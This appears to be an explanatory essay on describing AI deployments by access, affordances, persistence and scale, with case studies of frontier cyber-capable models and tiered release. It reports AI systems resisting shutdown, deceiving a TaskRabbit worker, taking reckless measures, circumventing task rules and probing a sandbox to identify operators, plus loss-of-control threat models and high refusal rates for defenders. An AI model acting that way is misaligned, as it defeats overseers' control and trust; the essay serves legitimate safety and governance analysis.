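# AI deployment as a matter of degree: access, affordances, persistence and scale

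## What deployment means and the four dimensions it can be split into

Deployment is the step from building an AI model to putting it to use. Companies and newspapers tend to use the word for the day a model is released to the public. Researchers use it more broadly, though their definitions differ. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, defined deployment as making a model available for use, for example inside a product or through an API (an application programming interface, which lets other people's software send requests to the model). Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, also counted applying a system to "certain real-world tasks", so a company that uses a model on its own code has deployed it even if no outsider can access it. They added that deployment comes in many types and degrees, and cited the gradient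 of release options that Irene Solaiman published in 2023.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, uses "deployment" even more broadly. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Under this definition, a deployment can exist even if nobody decided on one. Laws and company policies have their own definitions.

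A model is the set of trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without any software around them. A system is a model together with the software, tools, credentials and safeguards it runs with. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than a hundred experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A copy is one running process of a system, and many copies can share the same weights. Release means making a model available, in any form, to people outside the company that developed it. Internal deployment means use within that company only, whether before a release or without one.

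### One model from training to download

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic presented in 2026, shows how far the four dimensions of deployment can vary independently. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026) traces the model's skill at finding software flaws to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour; Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks. In coding training, a model generally writes a program, runs it in a sandbox (a walled-off computer) and receives a reward if the program works. A model at this stage therefore already has copies running, usually many, and a tool or two, although only the people who train it can reach it.

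A model can also have effects while it is being tested. Anthropic said Mythos Preview found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and other software in about a month of tests, although the company had not yet reported how many it had validated. Through its testers, a model can also reach members of the public who cannot yet use it. Shevlane and colleagues recount that before GPT-4's wider release in 2023, the evaluation group ARC Evals had the model write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

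Anthropic made a first early version of Mythos Preview available to its own staff on February 24, 2026, after reviewing the model's alignment, or whether it pursues the aims its developers intended. A forum post, *claude mythos preview system card* (2026), reproduces a passage from Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. In it, Anthropic wrote that staff had come to use the model broadly, often with greater affordances and less frequent human interaction than they gave earlier models, because it was reliable. Anthropic also acknowledged that when the model did fail, which was rare, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. The range of things the system could do therefore grew and human supervision decreased, while access remained limited to Anthropic's staff.

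That is more than outsiders usually learn. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer on internal deployment from the safety organisation Apollo Research, had found no public evidence about which affordances companies give the systems they use internally. Anthropic's passage provides some, but only in general terms, without a list of tools or a number of hours. Long internal use is not new. The primer notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and that Meta used a test-writing system called TestGen-LLM exclusively in-house, on Instagram and Facebook.

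Anthropic next gave Mythos Preview to selected partners. It explained in the system card that it had withheld the model from general availability because of the large increase in capabilities. The partners were part of a defensive security programme, Project Glasswing, and received the model so that they could find and patch flaws in code they control. General availability came with a successor model, for which Anthropic published a system card in June 2026 describing two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. In the terms above, these are two systems built on one model, and the one available to more people has tighter restrictions on what it can do.

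The last step, downloadable weights, is hypothetical for these models. If Anthropic published the weights, the file would do nothing until someone ran it. Each person who downloaded it would decide which tools to attach, whether to keep the filters, how long to run the model and how many copies to start. Anthropic could neither set those choices nor see them. Publishing the weights may well be the most consequential step of all, but it would not by itself give any copy a shell or a bank account.

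Shevlane and colleagues describe safe deployment as a gradual process, in which the developer increases a model's exposure to the outside world as evidence of its safety builds up. They extend this to internal use: a coding assistant for a company's own researchers could need evaluation before they start using it, because it might insert subtle vulnerabilities into their code. This account fits the Anthropic case only partly, because it treats exposure as a single quantity, and in that case the components of exposure changed at different times. The model gained tools and independence during internal use, when few people had access. Access then widened, but most users could get less out of the model.

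### The four dimensions

The four dimensions of deployment are access, affordances, persistence and scale. A public library with an AI assistant for questions about its catalogue can illustrate how each dimension can change while the others stay the same.

**Access** is who can reach a model and how deeply. Some people can only send it questions, while others can also fine-tune it (train it further), obtain its weights or use it with reduced safeguards. The library now opens its assistant, which has so far served the staff, to everyone with a card. This changes only who can use the assistant, because the library keeps the old limit of twenty conversations at a time, and the assistant has the same tools and still forgets each conversation when it ends.

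**Affordances** are the resources and channels through which a system can affect the world, such as a command line, a network connection or a payment account. They go together with permissions, which are what the system is authorised to do and may be less than it is able to do. Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can open a social media site and read the posts but lacks permission to publish any. If the library's assistant were in that position and a manager allowed it to reply to comments, its replies could embarrass the library in public, even though its users, hours and number of copies had not changed. A system with permission to publish but no route to the site is harmless for the moment because it cannot use that permission.

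**Persistence** is how long a system keeps working and what state it carries from one step or session to the next. The library lets the assistant keep notes on each reader between visits, so it can use a question from January when answering one in March. This doesn't change who can reach the assistant or what it can act on.

**Scale** is how many copies run, how much work they do, and whether they interact. One copy of the assistant has been working through the library's backlog of uncatalogued pamphlets. Over a weekend the library runs two hundred copies, with the same tools and the same staff in charge as before. Each copy describes one pamphlet at a time, saves the entry and starts afresh.

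These examples are a little artificial because they hold the other three dimensions fixed. Without the limit of twenty conversations, opening the assistant to every cardholder would also have increased its scale. A system can even use a change in one dimension to bring about a change in another. In the Playbook, Stix and colleagues point out that a system able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate computing resources to itself. Granting that ability changes the system's affordances, and the system may then use it to increase its own scale within a week. The dimensions vary separately in the sense that a change in one does not by itself reveal the state of the others, so it is worth recording all four.

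### Three earlier schemes

The split borrows from three earlier attempts to break deployment into parts. In an appendix, Shevlane and colleagues listed nine variables that a developer could adjust when test results look worrying. They were concerned with extreme harm from both misuse (harm that a person deliberately causes with a system) and misalignment (a system's pursuit of aims its developers or users did not intend). The other two schemes deal with loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. Bengio and colleagues define a deployment environment as a system's use case and the technical and institutional context in which it operates, and they single out three features: criticality, access and permissions. In the Playbook, Stix and colleagues use deployment context, affordances and permissions.

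| | Shevlane and colleagues: nine variables | Bengio and colleagues: deployment environment | Stix and colleagues: Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** (people's) | Depth of model access; number of end users, under "scale" | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| **Affordances** | Tool use | "Access" | Affordances |
| **Permissions** | Partly under use restrictions and autonomy | Permissions | Permissions |
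| **Persistence** | Length of action chains, under "autonomy"; persistent memory, under "tool use" | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| **Scale** | Scale: agents running at once, calls per day; global planning | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| *Stakes of the task* | Use restrictions; generality | Criticality | Deployment context |
| *Oversight* | Oversight and moderation | Outside the three features | Weighed when granting permissions |
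| *Capability* | Adjustments to the model | A separate condition for loss of control | Set aside as an "intrinsic" factor |

Several of the nine variables fit more than one row. "Scale" in the 2023 list covers both the number of people who use a model and the number of agents that run, which can differ greatly because one employee can start a thousand copies. "Global planning" refers to whether a model can see many users' conversations at once and plan across them, or deals with each user individually. It concerns what copies share, so it belongs under scale, though it could reasonably go under persistence.

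The two later schemes leave out the number of people who can reach a system. This fits their purpose, because the danger in a loss-of-control scenario comes from what the system can do, and a million users with a harmless chatbot add little to it. The omission of duration and number of copies is harder to explain. Bengio and colleagues expect that loss of control would require systems to work autonomously over extended periods, and they list the ability to create and maintain copies among the relevant capabilities. They treat both as facts about what a model can do, but a company also decides how long to let a system run and how many copies to start, and a description of the deployment should include those decisions. The close match between the two schemes is weaker support than it looks, because Charlotte Stix is the lead author of the Playbook and a member of the writing group of the *International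 AI Safety Report*.

The table also shows that "access" has two meanings, which are easy to confuse. Bengio and colleagues mean the system's access to the internet, cloud computing and outside tools. Buhl and colleagues mean people's access to the system when they write that its setting includes who can access it and how. Stix and colleagues use both meanings in their primer on internal deployment, where "privileged access" refers to employees (and other AI systems) that can reach an internal system, and "access permission" refers to the resources that the system itself can read. So "access was limited to a few partners" and "access was limited to a test network" can describe the same deployment, though the first is about who can use the system and the second is about what the system can reach. As a dimension, access always means people's access to the system, and whatever the system can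 reach counts as an affordance.

Persistence here means a system's running time and memory. This term, too, has other meanings. Bengio and colleagues use it for a system's capacity to keep operating despite attempts to shut it down, and the Playbook uses it to measure how hard a harmful course of events is to interrupt.

### Stakes, oversight and capability

The lower rows of the table list what the four dimensions leave out, because all of it matters to risk.

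The stakes of the task need their own entry because they depend on what surrounds the system. The same assistant with the same tools can move from a test database to a hospital's live one without any change in its own set-up. In the Playbook, Stix and colleagues compare a system that scans and transliterates archival documents for a military with one in active use in a targeting system. The two could in principle have the same number of users, running time and number of copies, but they would not be equally dangerous. Their list of high-stakes settings includes critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. By that standard, an AI company that uses a model to build the next one has a high-stakes deployment before any customer has used the model.

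Oversight differs in kind from the other entries because it is mostly a response to them. Somebody reads the logs, a filter stops certain outputs, or a person approves each payment. It overlaps somewhat with permissions. A system with permission to run arbitrary code on a machine can do so without its user's knowledge, as Stix and colleagues note in the Playbook, so granting a permission can also reduce oversight. The two are still worth listing separately. A system without a network connection and a system whose connection an engineer watches may look equally safe on a given afternoon, but the safety of the second depends on the engineer.

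The sources disagree about whether to start from capability. Shevlane and colleagues do, arguing that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. They also warn that even a restricted, scaled-back deployment could pose extreme risk if the model is sufficiently capable and poorly aligned. If they are right, no limits on access, tools, hours and copies would make such a model safe, and a profile showing a limited deployment could give false comfort. In the Playbook, Stix and colleagues set capabilities aside for a practical reason. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, what these consist of, or at what level any of them becomes dangerous, whereas a company can remove a tool today. They admit that this approach will work only for a limited time. Restrictions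 make systems less useful, so commercial pressure will weaken them, and more advanced systems may persuade people to lift them or find a way around them.

The warning from 2023 seems the more important consideration for the most capable models, and it is why any description of a deployment needs an account of the model's capabilities alongside it, though capability need not be part of the description itself. A model's capabilities come from its training and the software around it, and evaluators need days or weeks to measure them, whereas an administrator can change a permission in a minute. Capability test results also depend on the tools the testers supplied, because a system's affordances partly determine how close it gets to the limit of its capabilities. A test without internet access is therefore weak evidence of what the same model can do with it. Propensity, which is what a model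 tends to do when it has the chance, should be reported alongside capability, and Bengio and colleagues treat it as a separate condition.

### A blank deployment profile

A deployment profile is a dated record of one system's access, affordances, permissions, persistence and scale. The nearest existing pattern is the scope entry of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, the scope identifies the model and how its developer trained it, then describes the deployment in plain sentences: anyone with a free online account can use the model through an API, and an AI assistant flags suspected violations of the usage policy to a member of staff. The sketch also has something like an expiry clause. Its argument allows a margin for further training and for a year's expected improvement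 in prompting and surrounding software, and once the system exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new case. A profile needs the same clause because a record of a deployment can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

| Entry | What to record | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | Model and version; surrounding software; safeguards in place | |
| **Date** | Day of the record; who made it; changes that would make it out of date | |
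| **Access** | Which people can reach the model, and how deeply | |
| **Affordances** | Resources and channels through which the system can affect the world | |
| **Permissions** | What the system may do with them, and who authorised it | |
| **Persistence** | How long the system keeps working; what it carries forward | |
| **Scale** | Copies running; work done; whether copies interact | |
| *Beside the profile: stakes* | The task, its setting, and what depends on it | |
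| *Beside the profile: oversight* | Who or what watches the system, and who can stop it | |
| *Beside the profile: capability and propensity* | Test results, with the date and the tools the testers supplied | |

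## Recording who can reach a model

People often describe access, the first dimension of a deployment profile, with a single scale from closed to open. Buhl and colleagues cited the version in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which Solaiman based on generative AI systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022.

### Six levels from closed to open

| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example |
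|---|---|---|
| **Fully closed** | Nothing, and sometimes no knowledge that the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| **Gradual or staged** | Access that widens over a planned period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| **Hosted** | A web page or chat window on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| **Cloud-based or API** | Queries from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| **Downloadable** | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
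| **Fully open** | Everything, including training data and code | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

The history behind the scale starts with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI released four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, while it and outside partners researched the harm the model might do. Releasing the model in stages caused some argument at the time, though other researchers still recommend it. In Solaiman's timeline, developers mostly released language models openly until GPT-2, then more often limited or closed access, especially at large companies and for models with more than about six billion parameters.

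An access entry is of little use without a date because a model's access level can change. Staged release differs from the rest of the list because it is a schedule that takes a model through other levels. GPT-2 began as a staged release and would count as downloadable today. The schedule can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

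The scale also measures the depth of access more than the number of people who have it. Solaiman treats gating, which means admitting only selected people, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or a download. A hosted model may therefore have fifty invited users or fifty million users. Gating works better for hosted models than for downloads, because a developer can close a hosted account but cannot stop an approved researcher from passing on a file. Solaiman still considers gating a download useful, though unreliable.

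### Availability and usable access

Two years later, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argued in *Beyond Release* that the debate about release had been too narrow, because a developer can make a model available without many people being able to use it. They divide usable access (which they call "access") into three parts. Resourcing is whether people can get and pay for the hardware. Technical usability is whether they have the skills, interfaces and software to work with the model. Utility is whether the model does something they need, for instance in their own language.

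Their main example of an open model that is hard to use is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download under Meta's licence. Loading them at reduced precision takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 for the chips alone. Running the model at its original precision with the longest inputs it accepts takes twelve chips, which cost about $300,000. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes a larger open-weight model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026. At one byte per parameter, its weights would fill at least 35 H100s, or about $875,000 of chips at the same price. Compression could reduce that, but the hardware would still cost more than a laptop.

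A closed model can be far easier to use than an open one. Nobody outside the company can download it, but if the company puts it on a free web page, a billion people with browsers could use it without technical knowledge. It can also be cheaper for developers. Solaiman and colleagues report that in early 2025, developers paid $3 per million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) to send text to Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $5 to send it to the open Llama 3.1 405B through an outside host.

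The cost of hardware is a poor safeguard, because the people it keeps out are mostly students, small charities and academics. A criminal group with money can rent the chips by the hour, or use a smaller model trained to imitate the large one. Solaiman and colleagues note that such models, made from DeepSeek's R1, could already run on a personal computer.

### What the access entry should contain

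An access entry needs a separate line for each group of people, because one model often reaches several groups on different terms. Each line should give the size of the group and how people join it, whether by signing up, paying, proving who they are or being invited. Size should be counted in people rather than accounts, because one approved organisation may have three hundred employees using a single account, and a developer who builds a product on an API brings in customers whom the model's developer doesn't know about.

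The next thing to record is the depth of access, meaning whether people can query the model, fine-tune it or obtain its weights. Fine-tuning needs particular care because it can undo a model's safety training. Solaiman and colleagues cite research in which this happened to closed models that customers fine-tuned through an API, even when the customers meant no harm. A company that offers fine-tuning therefore gives its customers some control over the model's safeguards, regardless of its usage policy.

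The entry should then describe the safeguards that apply to each group, and distinguish refusals trained into the model from filters that run separately on the company's servers. When the company publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them gets the model without those filters, and anyone with the skill can also try to train the refusals away.

Finally, the entry should say whether the company can withdraw access, and how quickly. If the company hosts the model, it can block a user or switch the service off. If it has published the weights, it can take down the file, which makes new downloads harder but doesn't remove existing copies.

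The entry should also include employees, whom a scale of release leaves out. They are usually the smallest group and have the deepest access. Some handle the weights or test the model without its filters. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview before any partner had it. Contractors and outside testers who receive a version with reduced safeguards need a separate line with an end date. Otherwise, a profile may accurately describe the filtered public product but omit the version that could do the most damage.

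### How the number of users affects the chance of misuse

The size of a group matters because a developer cannot tell in advance which user means harm. Suppose that a share *p* of users is both able and willing to do serious harm with a model. The chance that any one user is not such a person is 1 − *p*. If users are independent of each other, the chance that none of *n* users is such a person is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one is therefore

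1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Nobody knows *p*. If we assume it is one in a million, the chance is 0.05% with 500 users and 63% with a million. A different guess could change both figures a lot.

| Assumed *p* | 500 users | 10,000 users | 1 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.005% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.05% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |

If a model has *n* users and each has probability *p* of being dangerous, the important quantity is *n* times *p*, the expected number of dangerous users. While that number is small, it nearly equals the chance of having at least one. When it reaches 1, that chance is 63%, and above 1 it is more useful to ask how many dangerous users there are. With a billion users and *p* at one in a million, the expected number is a thousand.

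The low result for small groups shouldn't be reassuring when the group is selected insiders, because the calculation treats the 500 as if the company had drawn them at random from the public. Insiders who have passed background checks should be less likely than strangers to want to do harm, but deep access makes them much more able to do it. An employee with the weights can remove the refusals and filters that a malicious stranger has to get past. A criminal group or foreign intelligence service that wants the model will also seek out these 500 people and try to bribe them or steal their passwords. If *p* for this group were one in a thousand, the chance would be 39%. At one in 500 it would be 63%, the same as for a million strangers.

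The assumption that users are independent also fails for insiders. If one of them leaks the weights, as happened with Stable Diffusion, the number of people with deep access is no longer 500. So a small number of insiders is good evidence of low risk only when combined with good security and a way for colleagues to report concerns.

By the same reasoning, when a model has several groups of users, the chance that at least one user is dangerous is 1 minus the product of each group's chance of containing nobody dangerous. For example, a million people might use a filtered version, with the filters reducing *p* to one in ten million, while 1,000 approved specialists use an unfiltered version with *p* at one in 100,000. The groups contribute 9.5% and 1%, and the chance for both together is about 10.4%. If the company gave everyone the unfiltered version, with the same *p* as for the specialists,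 the chance would be over 99.9%. This is the simplest argument for tiers of access, and it depends entirely on the filters working. The formula measures only the chance that a dangerous user exists, not how bad the harm would be, and it does not apply to misalignment, where the danger does not come from a user's intentions.

### OpenAI's tiers for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, and the first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's risk framework. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still made the model widely available, but with different abilities for different users.

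The public version will review code for security problems and write patches. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. A small group of "alpha testers" received the full abilities. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government, but declined to name the organisations.

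Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems, falls between these groups. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026), thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were already using it. Its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, offers OpenAI's mainline models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specialised cyber models for more sensitive jobs. Some Daybreak organisations got Astra first. Paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

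An access entry for Astra in its first week would look roughly like this.

| Group | Size and way in | Depth and safeguards | Can OpenAI withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's staff** | For the company to fill in | For the company to fill in | Yes, unless someone has copied the weights |
| **Alpha testers** | Small; selected by OpenAI | Full cyber abilities | Yes, while OpenAI hosts the model |
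| **Daybreak organisations** | A limited set at first; approved by OpenAI | Early access; wider cyber abilities to come through Daybreak Blue | Yes, while OpenAI hosts the model |
| **Paying ChatGPT users and API developers** | Anyone who pays and is eligible | Queries; refusals of advanced cyber requests | Yes, by closing accounts |

These tiers developed from earlier ones. In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme in which users prove who they are to get more capable models. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes one of these models, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to answer questions about exploits and malware that its standard models refused. OpenAI followed it in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running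 into high refusal rates across the leading models. A request to test a flaw looks much the same whether the person asking plans to fix the flaw or exploit it, so a company that wants to help only those fixing flaws needs to know who is asking.

Knowing who is asking has limited value, because someone with a defender's stolen password or API key gets the defender's abilities. Permission to use a model also doesn't ensure that an organization can use it. A small water company, for example, may qualify for Daybreak but have nobody who can operate it. OpenAI has in effect acknowledged this by committing $1 billion in credit for its own products, along with training and technical support, to utilities, local governments, community banks and others without large security budgets.

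### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

Such tiers are impossible once the weights are public. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, addressed this problem on December 3, 2026, with a policy on what it calls systemic risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu (刘, 2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the filters on DeepSeek's own service do not come with the weights, and that the company has less control over a model after publishing it. DeepSeek therefore assesses publication of the weights separately from use through its website and API.

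DeepSeek sorts each unreleased model into one of three tiers, separately for each type of risk. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* sets them out:

- **L1:** The model is less capable in that area than the strongest open-weight models. DeepSeek may publish the weights after an ordinary safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight models but falls short of the frontier, meaning the best models that companies offer only through controlled channels. DeepSeek must compare the remaining risk with its "red lines", put safeguards in place and get the approval of a new ethics committee.
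- **L3:** The model matches or exceeds the frontier. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the assessment shows a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and the company has recorded this in writing.

Cheng (程, 2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that the conditions for L2 include tests without the filters. According to Liu, every model intended for publication undergoes these tests. This is the right test, because a stranger's copy will run without the filters. DeepSeek must also consider publishing an L2 model in stages, a return to the method used in 2019. Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技), in *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can delay publication, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

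L1's weakness is that it depends on what other companies have already published, not on how much harm a model could do. Each time somebody publishes a stronger model, the limit for an ordinary assessment rises, and a model that would have needed the committee's approval in spring may not need it in autumn. This is partly reasonable, since a model weaker than one that anybody can already download adds little danger. But if every company reasons in the same way, the limit can keep rising without anyone deciding that the total risk is acceptable. DeepSeek seems aware of the problem, because Cheng reports that its risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one. The committee decides how much the cumulative figure counts, and its members come from DeepSeek's own teams, with outside experts only when necessary. Outsiders should at least get a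 summary of the test results and the reasons for publication in the document that accompanies each model.

### Weighing restriction against its costs

The strongest argument for restriction is that publishing weights cannot be undone, while a company that waits can still publish later. Open weights also suit attackers, who can run the model on their own machines and change its settings. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The finding does not show that the attacks would have failed without the model, or that the attackers couldn't have used a hosted one. But filters would not have been much of an obstacle to them. According to Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação*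 (2026), Concordia AI, a consultancy that DeepSeek commissioned to evaluate its V4 Pro model, concluded that malicious users with enough technical knowledge could get around the model's safeguards.

One objection to restricting access is that it concentrates power. Solaiman argues that when a few companies control the most capable models, they also gain influence over how AI develops and whose values it reflects. With Astra, OpenAI decides which defenders get the full model and does not name them. Fortune notes that OpenAI also regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so the company that sets the restriction also sells exemptions from it. Open weights are only a partial remedy. If a model needs hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips, publishing it spreads power to other companies and governments much more than to the public.

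Restricting access can also shut out independent researchers, but how much they lose depends on what access remains. Studying a model's inner workings generally requires the weights, but researchers can often study its behaviour without them. In October 2026 the Beijing group Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through the public API, with no money, free computing or special access from the company. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that after a warning of imminent shutdown the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, and in 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often appeared to recognise the tests, so the figures may not match its behaviour in ordinary use. Even so, the group learned something important using access that any paying customer has.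 If DeepSeek had offered the model only to partners it chose, Fangcun would have needed its consent to run the tests. Closing a model to the public altogether therefore greatly reduces outside scrutiny, but much of that scrutiny remains possible with a public version that refuses some requests.

The remaining objection is that restricting access to a model gains little time. The time gained depends on the open-weight lag, the period between a closed model reaching some level of ability and a downloadable model matching it. In at least one skill the lag has been very short. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In July, according to The Wire China, Kimi K3 replaced Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding (building the visible part of websites) within a day of K3's release. That test is narrow, and a model that excels at building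 web pages can still be mediocre at breaking into computers. DeepSeek's L2 tier is not empty, which indicates that the best open models have not caught up with the frontier in every area.

The lag also depends on what other companies decide to publish. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models. If that continues, the lag in hacking could grow even as the lag in other abilities shrinks, though one company with a strong model and different views on what to publish would be enough to end it.

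A short delay can still help if defenders use it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) justifies the programme as a way to reach defenders before attackers have similar tools at scale. The Chinese company Z.AI did something similar with an open model, carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. On this evidence, there is a good case for restricting the most dangerous abilities for some months, provided that somebody is patching in the meantime and ordinary access stays open enough for groups like Fangcun. The case for restricting them indefinitely is weaker, because the benefit shrinks as open models catch up, while the company keeps its power over who may use the model.

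## Recording what a system is able and allowed to do

After access, a deployment profile records a system's affordances (what it can reach) and permissions (what it may do there). The idea of affordances comes from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a January 2024 preprint by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research. They wanted auditors to be able to check every cause of the harm an AI system might do, so they worked backwards from the system's effects on the world to the behaviour that produces them, and then to the capabilities, propensities and available affordances that the behaviour depends on.

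### Why a capability needs an affordance

A capability has no effect until the system has some means of using it. A system may be very good at browsing the web, but without an internet connection it cannot browse anything. Sharkey and colleagues therefore separate three senses in which a system "can" do something:

- **Absolute capabilities** are everything the system could do if it had any affordances one cares to imagine. A chatbot whose weights are in cold storage, loaded on no computer, still has the absolute capability to chat.
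- **Contextual capabilities** are what the system could do right now with the affordances it has. The chatbot in storage has none.
- **Reachable capabilities** are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position. A model may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator there.

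Let *C*(*A*) be the set of things a system can do with a set of affordances *A*, and let *A*₀ be the affordances it has now. Its contextual capabilities are *C*(*A*₀). Some of these may let it obtain more affordances, which gives a larger set *A*₁. With *A*₁ it may be able to obtain still more, and so on until it can obtain no more. If *A*\* is the final set, the reachable capabilities are *C*(*A*\*). The contextual capabilities are therefore a subset of the reachable ones, which are a subset of the absolute ones.

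Connecting a system to something new increases its contextual and reachable capabilities but not its absolute capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend auditing any proposed change in affordances, even when the model hasn't changed. During training on a fixed dataset, a model's absolute capabilities may grow a great deal, but it can only output predictions. A model that trains by interacting with the outside world, however, has affordances long before its release. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that the usual distinction between training and deployment matters for risk only because it roughly tracks a change in affordances.

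*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) distinguishes the generic claim that Jian can hit a home run from the specific claim that he can hit one on the next pitch. Most statements about AI capabilities, such as "this model can break into corporate networks", are generic. Someone judging the risk of a particular deployment needs a specific claim about whether this system, with these connections, could break into this network today.

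The framework classifies some things differently from a deployment profile. It treats the number of people a system interacts with as an affordance, whereas a profile records that number under access. It also treats standing instructions and reference documents as part of the system. If a company adds the manual for a hacking tool to those instructions, the system may gain skills that the model lacked. The change therefore belongs in the profile's first row, under surrounding software, even if nobody has connected anything to the system.

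### What the system may do, what it was given and what it can reach

The affordances and permissions entries are easier to fill in as three lists: what the system is permitted to do, what people have given it, intentionally or not (such as tools, network routes and credentials), and what it can reach by using them. The second and third lists correspond to contextual and reachable capabilities in the framework. The first has no counterpart there because it depends on a decision by someone with authority over the system, and that decision may be unclear or may never have been made.

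The record should include how each permission takes effect. Some permissions are built into the software, such as a credential that opens only one folder. These limit what the system can do, so they shorten the other two lists. Sharkey and colleagues suggest several for advanced agents, which would have to ask a person before they could access the internet, spend money, run code or start new copies of themselves. Other permissions exist only as instructions, and telling a system not to open a folder doesn't remove its access to that folder.

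Models often break such instructions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated environment. AISI sets a scope and rules for each task, and checks the transcripts so that cheating does not inflate its estimates of capability. The Decoder reports that all five models in one AISI study tried to get around the rules, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These figures include shortcuts and workarounds as well as explicitly prohibited actions, so they overstate how often a model does something dangerous. They are still too high to assume that a written rule will prevent an action as reliably as a technical restriction would.

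The given list should describe what each connection lets the system do, because the name of a tool reveals little. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which proposes a framework for governing AI agents, makes this argument with the example of a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. One connector lets an agent read proposed changes, commit code of its own and more. (The paper uses "affordances" for an agent's components and design, and "capabilities" for things like executing code, so its capabilities are closer to what this entry records.)

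A record of what a system can reach should also include information. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

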